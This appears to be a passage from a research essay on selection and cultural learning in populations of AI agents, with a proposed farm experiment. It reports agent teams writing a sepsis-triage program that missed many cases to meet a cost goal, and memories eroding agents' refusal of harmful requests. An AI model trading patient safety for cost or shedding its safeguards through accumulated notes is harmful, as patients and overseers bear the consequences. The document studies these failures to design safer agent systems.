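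In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so at least 27 had to be treated. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

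The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. A model's ability, or its result on one task, therefore predicted poorly how its teams would behave.

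Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across the models, single agents' safety scores averaged 24 points higher than teams', but only about 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This explanation was weaker for news articles.

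The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

These gaps appeared within a single project, but the experiment had no selection, and the two goals conflicted by design. Teams that missed more sepsis cases also spent less. If agents were copied for spending less, the less safe teams would have been fitter.

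### What a designer can change

Whoever runs an artificial loop can change conditions that were fixed in human evolution, most simply by selecting more often. If culture moves behaviour at a steady rate, halving the length of a generation halves *k*. But it also halves the evidence behind each score. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will get four, five or six right out of ten only about two thirds of the time, so a program that selects after ten tasks will often copy agents that were just lucky. If the noisier scores also halve *s*, the lag *k*/*s* stays the same.

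Short generations also favour quick gains. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied programs that choose a network's learning rate, the size of its training steps. A high rate makes the network's errors fluctuate, but the network can make more progress, and the fluctuations can shrink later. Programs that evaluated results after 100 steps chose rates several orders of magnitude too low. Similarly, daily selection might eliminate an agent that spends its first day building tools it would use all month.

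The size of this problem varies. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021), judging complete training runs clearly improved results on some datasets but made little difference on a set of clothing images.

Scoring an agent's whole lifetime avoids the bias towards quick gains and detects habits whose harm appears late. The main drawback is that it takes so long. A thousand generations of 30 days each would take 82 years, and adding computers would not help much, because each generation has to wait for the one before. Even a lifetime score would leave out the harm that an agent's notes do to later generations, unless the program tracked which agents used them.

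A designer can instead delete agents' memories at each selection step, so that culture starts over instead of accumulating. A reset at round 60 would have erased the customer-service agent's lesson about refunds, along with everything useful from the previous 59 rounds. Later generations in Cook and colleagues' experiments built on that kind of useful knowledge. Blocking bad actions preserves it, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that such controls usually leave in place the memory that prompted the action.

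Another option is to reward agents during their lives for the quantity that selection uses. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a reward designed so that an agent maximises its fitness by maximising its reward. Such a reward seems to remove the conflict between the two loops but can make learning harder.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated an animal whose fitness was the number of time steps it was not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners of a small grid. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and many produced higher fitness than any that depended on hunger alone. The best one also penalised thirst slightly, which helped the animal learn to drink before it tried to eat. Too large a penalty lowered fitness, because the animal then put drinking ahead of eating.

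An animal rewarded only for avoiding hunger had the right objective but was slow to discover that drinking helped. Rewarding drinking as well works as long as thirsty animals cannot eat. If the environment changed so that they could, the extra reward would lead them to waste time drinking. Rewarding the score directly avoids that risk but may slow learning.

Designers can also filter what agents save or share. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards reduced the share of harmful updates that agents saved from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The checks agreed with later performance only about 56% of the time, so the safeguards mostly made agents more cautious rather than better at telling good updates from bad. In Bull and colleagues' simulation, a filter that stopped half of all harmful changes would also have done little to help the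 genes when culture was fast.

Adding good examples also has a drawback. When Zhao and colleagues put refusals of harmful requests into an agent's memory, the agent became safer but completed fewer ordinary tasks. A lighter measure is to tell agents to use memories only for reference and decide for themselves. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, this instruction raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

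### An experiment to separate speed from direction

An experiment could vary speed, inner objective and cultural persistence separately. Suppose 40 agents each run a simulated farm. Every agent inherits weights that influence which farming practices it tries and how readily it imitates other agents. At the end of each generation, a program copies the agents with the largest total harvests and makes small random changes to the copies' weights.

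During the generation, agents see only one another's daily crops, and they copy practices that seem to increase them. The daily crop is therefore the inner objective, and the total harvest is fitness. The experimenter would control three things:

- **Speed.** Agents exchange notes 1, 10 or 100 times per generation, with the same number of farming days and the same amount of computing.
- **Inner objective.** Practices that increase the daily crop also increase the total harvest, have no consistent effect on it, or reduce it by exhausting the soil.
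- **Persistence.** The program either deletes all notes at each selection step or passes them to the next generation.

This makes 18 combinations. With 20 runs of each and 50 generations per run, the experiment would need 720,000 agent lifetimes, so the farms would have to be simple and the models small. New practices should build on old ones, because otherwise agents would soon run out of things to discover, and selection could catch up even if they kept their notes.

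The agents should first evolve without exchanging notes until their harvests stop improving. They then start exchanging notes, and the first generation after that shows whether a gap can open before selection responds. To measure the gap, the experimenter would give copies of the same agents the best available practices and compare the copies' harvests with those the agents achieved on their own. Comparing the agents with another population that never exchanges notes would show whether culture had helped or harmed them.

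| Effect of copied practices on total harvest | Notes | Prediction if speed is enough | Prediction if direction also matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase it | Deleted | Faster exchange widens the gap | Faster exchange narrows the gap |
| Increase it | Kept | Faster exchange widens the gap | The gap narrows further over generations |
| No consistent effect | Either | Faster exchange widens the gap | Little average change |
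| Reduce it | Deleted | Faster exchange widens the gap | The gap widens at first, then selection closes it |
| Reduce it | Kept | Faster exchange widens the gap | The gap widens and persists |

In the first generation, only the helpful practices can distinguish between the two readings of premise 3, because both readings predict that exchanging harmful practices faster will make things worse. If harvests fell further below their potential as agents shared helpful practices more often, speed itself would be causing harm. If harvests rose, the stronger reading would be false for these agents.

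Persistence matters most when the practices are harmful. With an *s* of 0.5, the moving-target model predicts that the gap would have almost closed by the fifth generation if the program deleted the notes, but would be near its maximum if it kept them. If the gap were the same in both versions, that would be evidence against the explanation based on accumulated culture.

The inner objective stays fixed in this design, which is necessary for a clean comparison but prevents selection from changing what agents want. The agents in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), like Ackley and Littman's, inherit what they find rewarding. A second version of the farm experiment could similarly let agents inherit how much they care about the daily crop. It would test whether selection can correct what agents want before new practices make the correction out of date.
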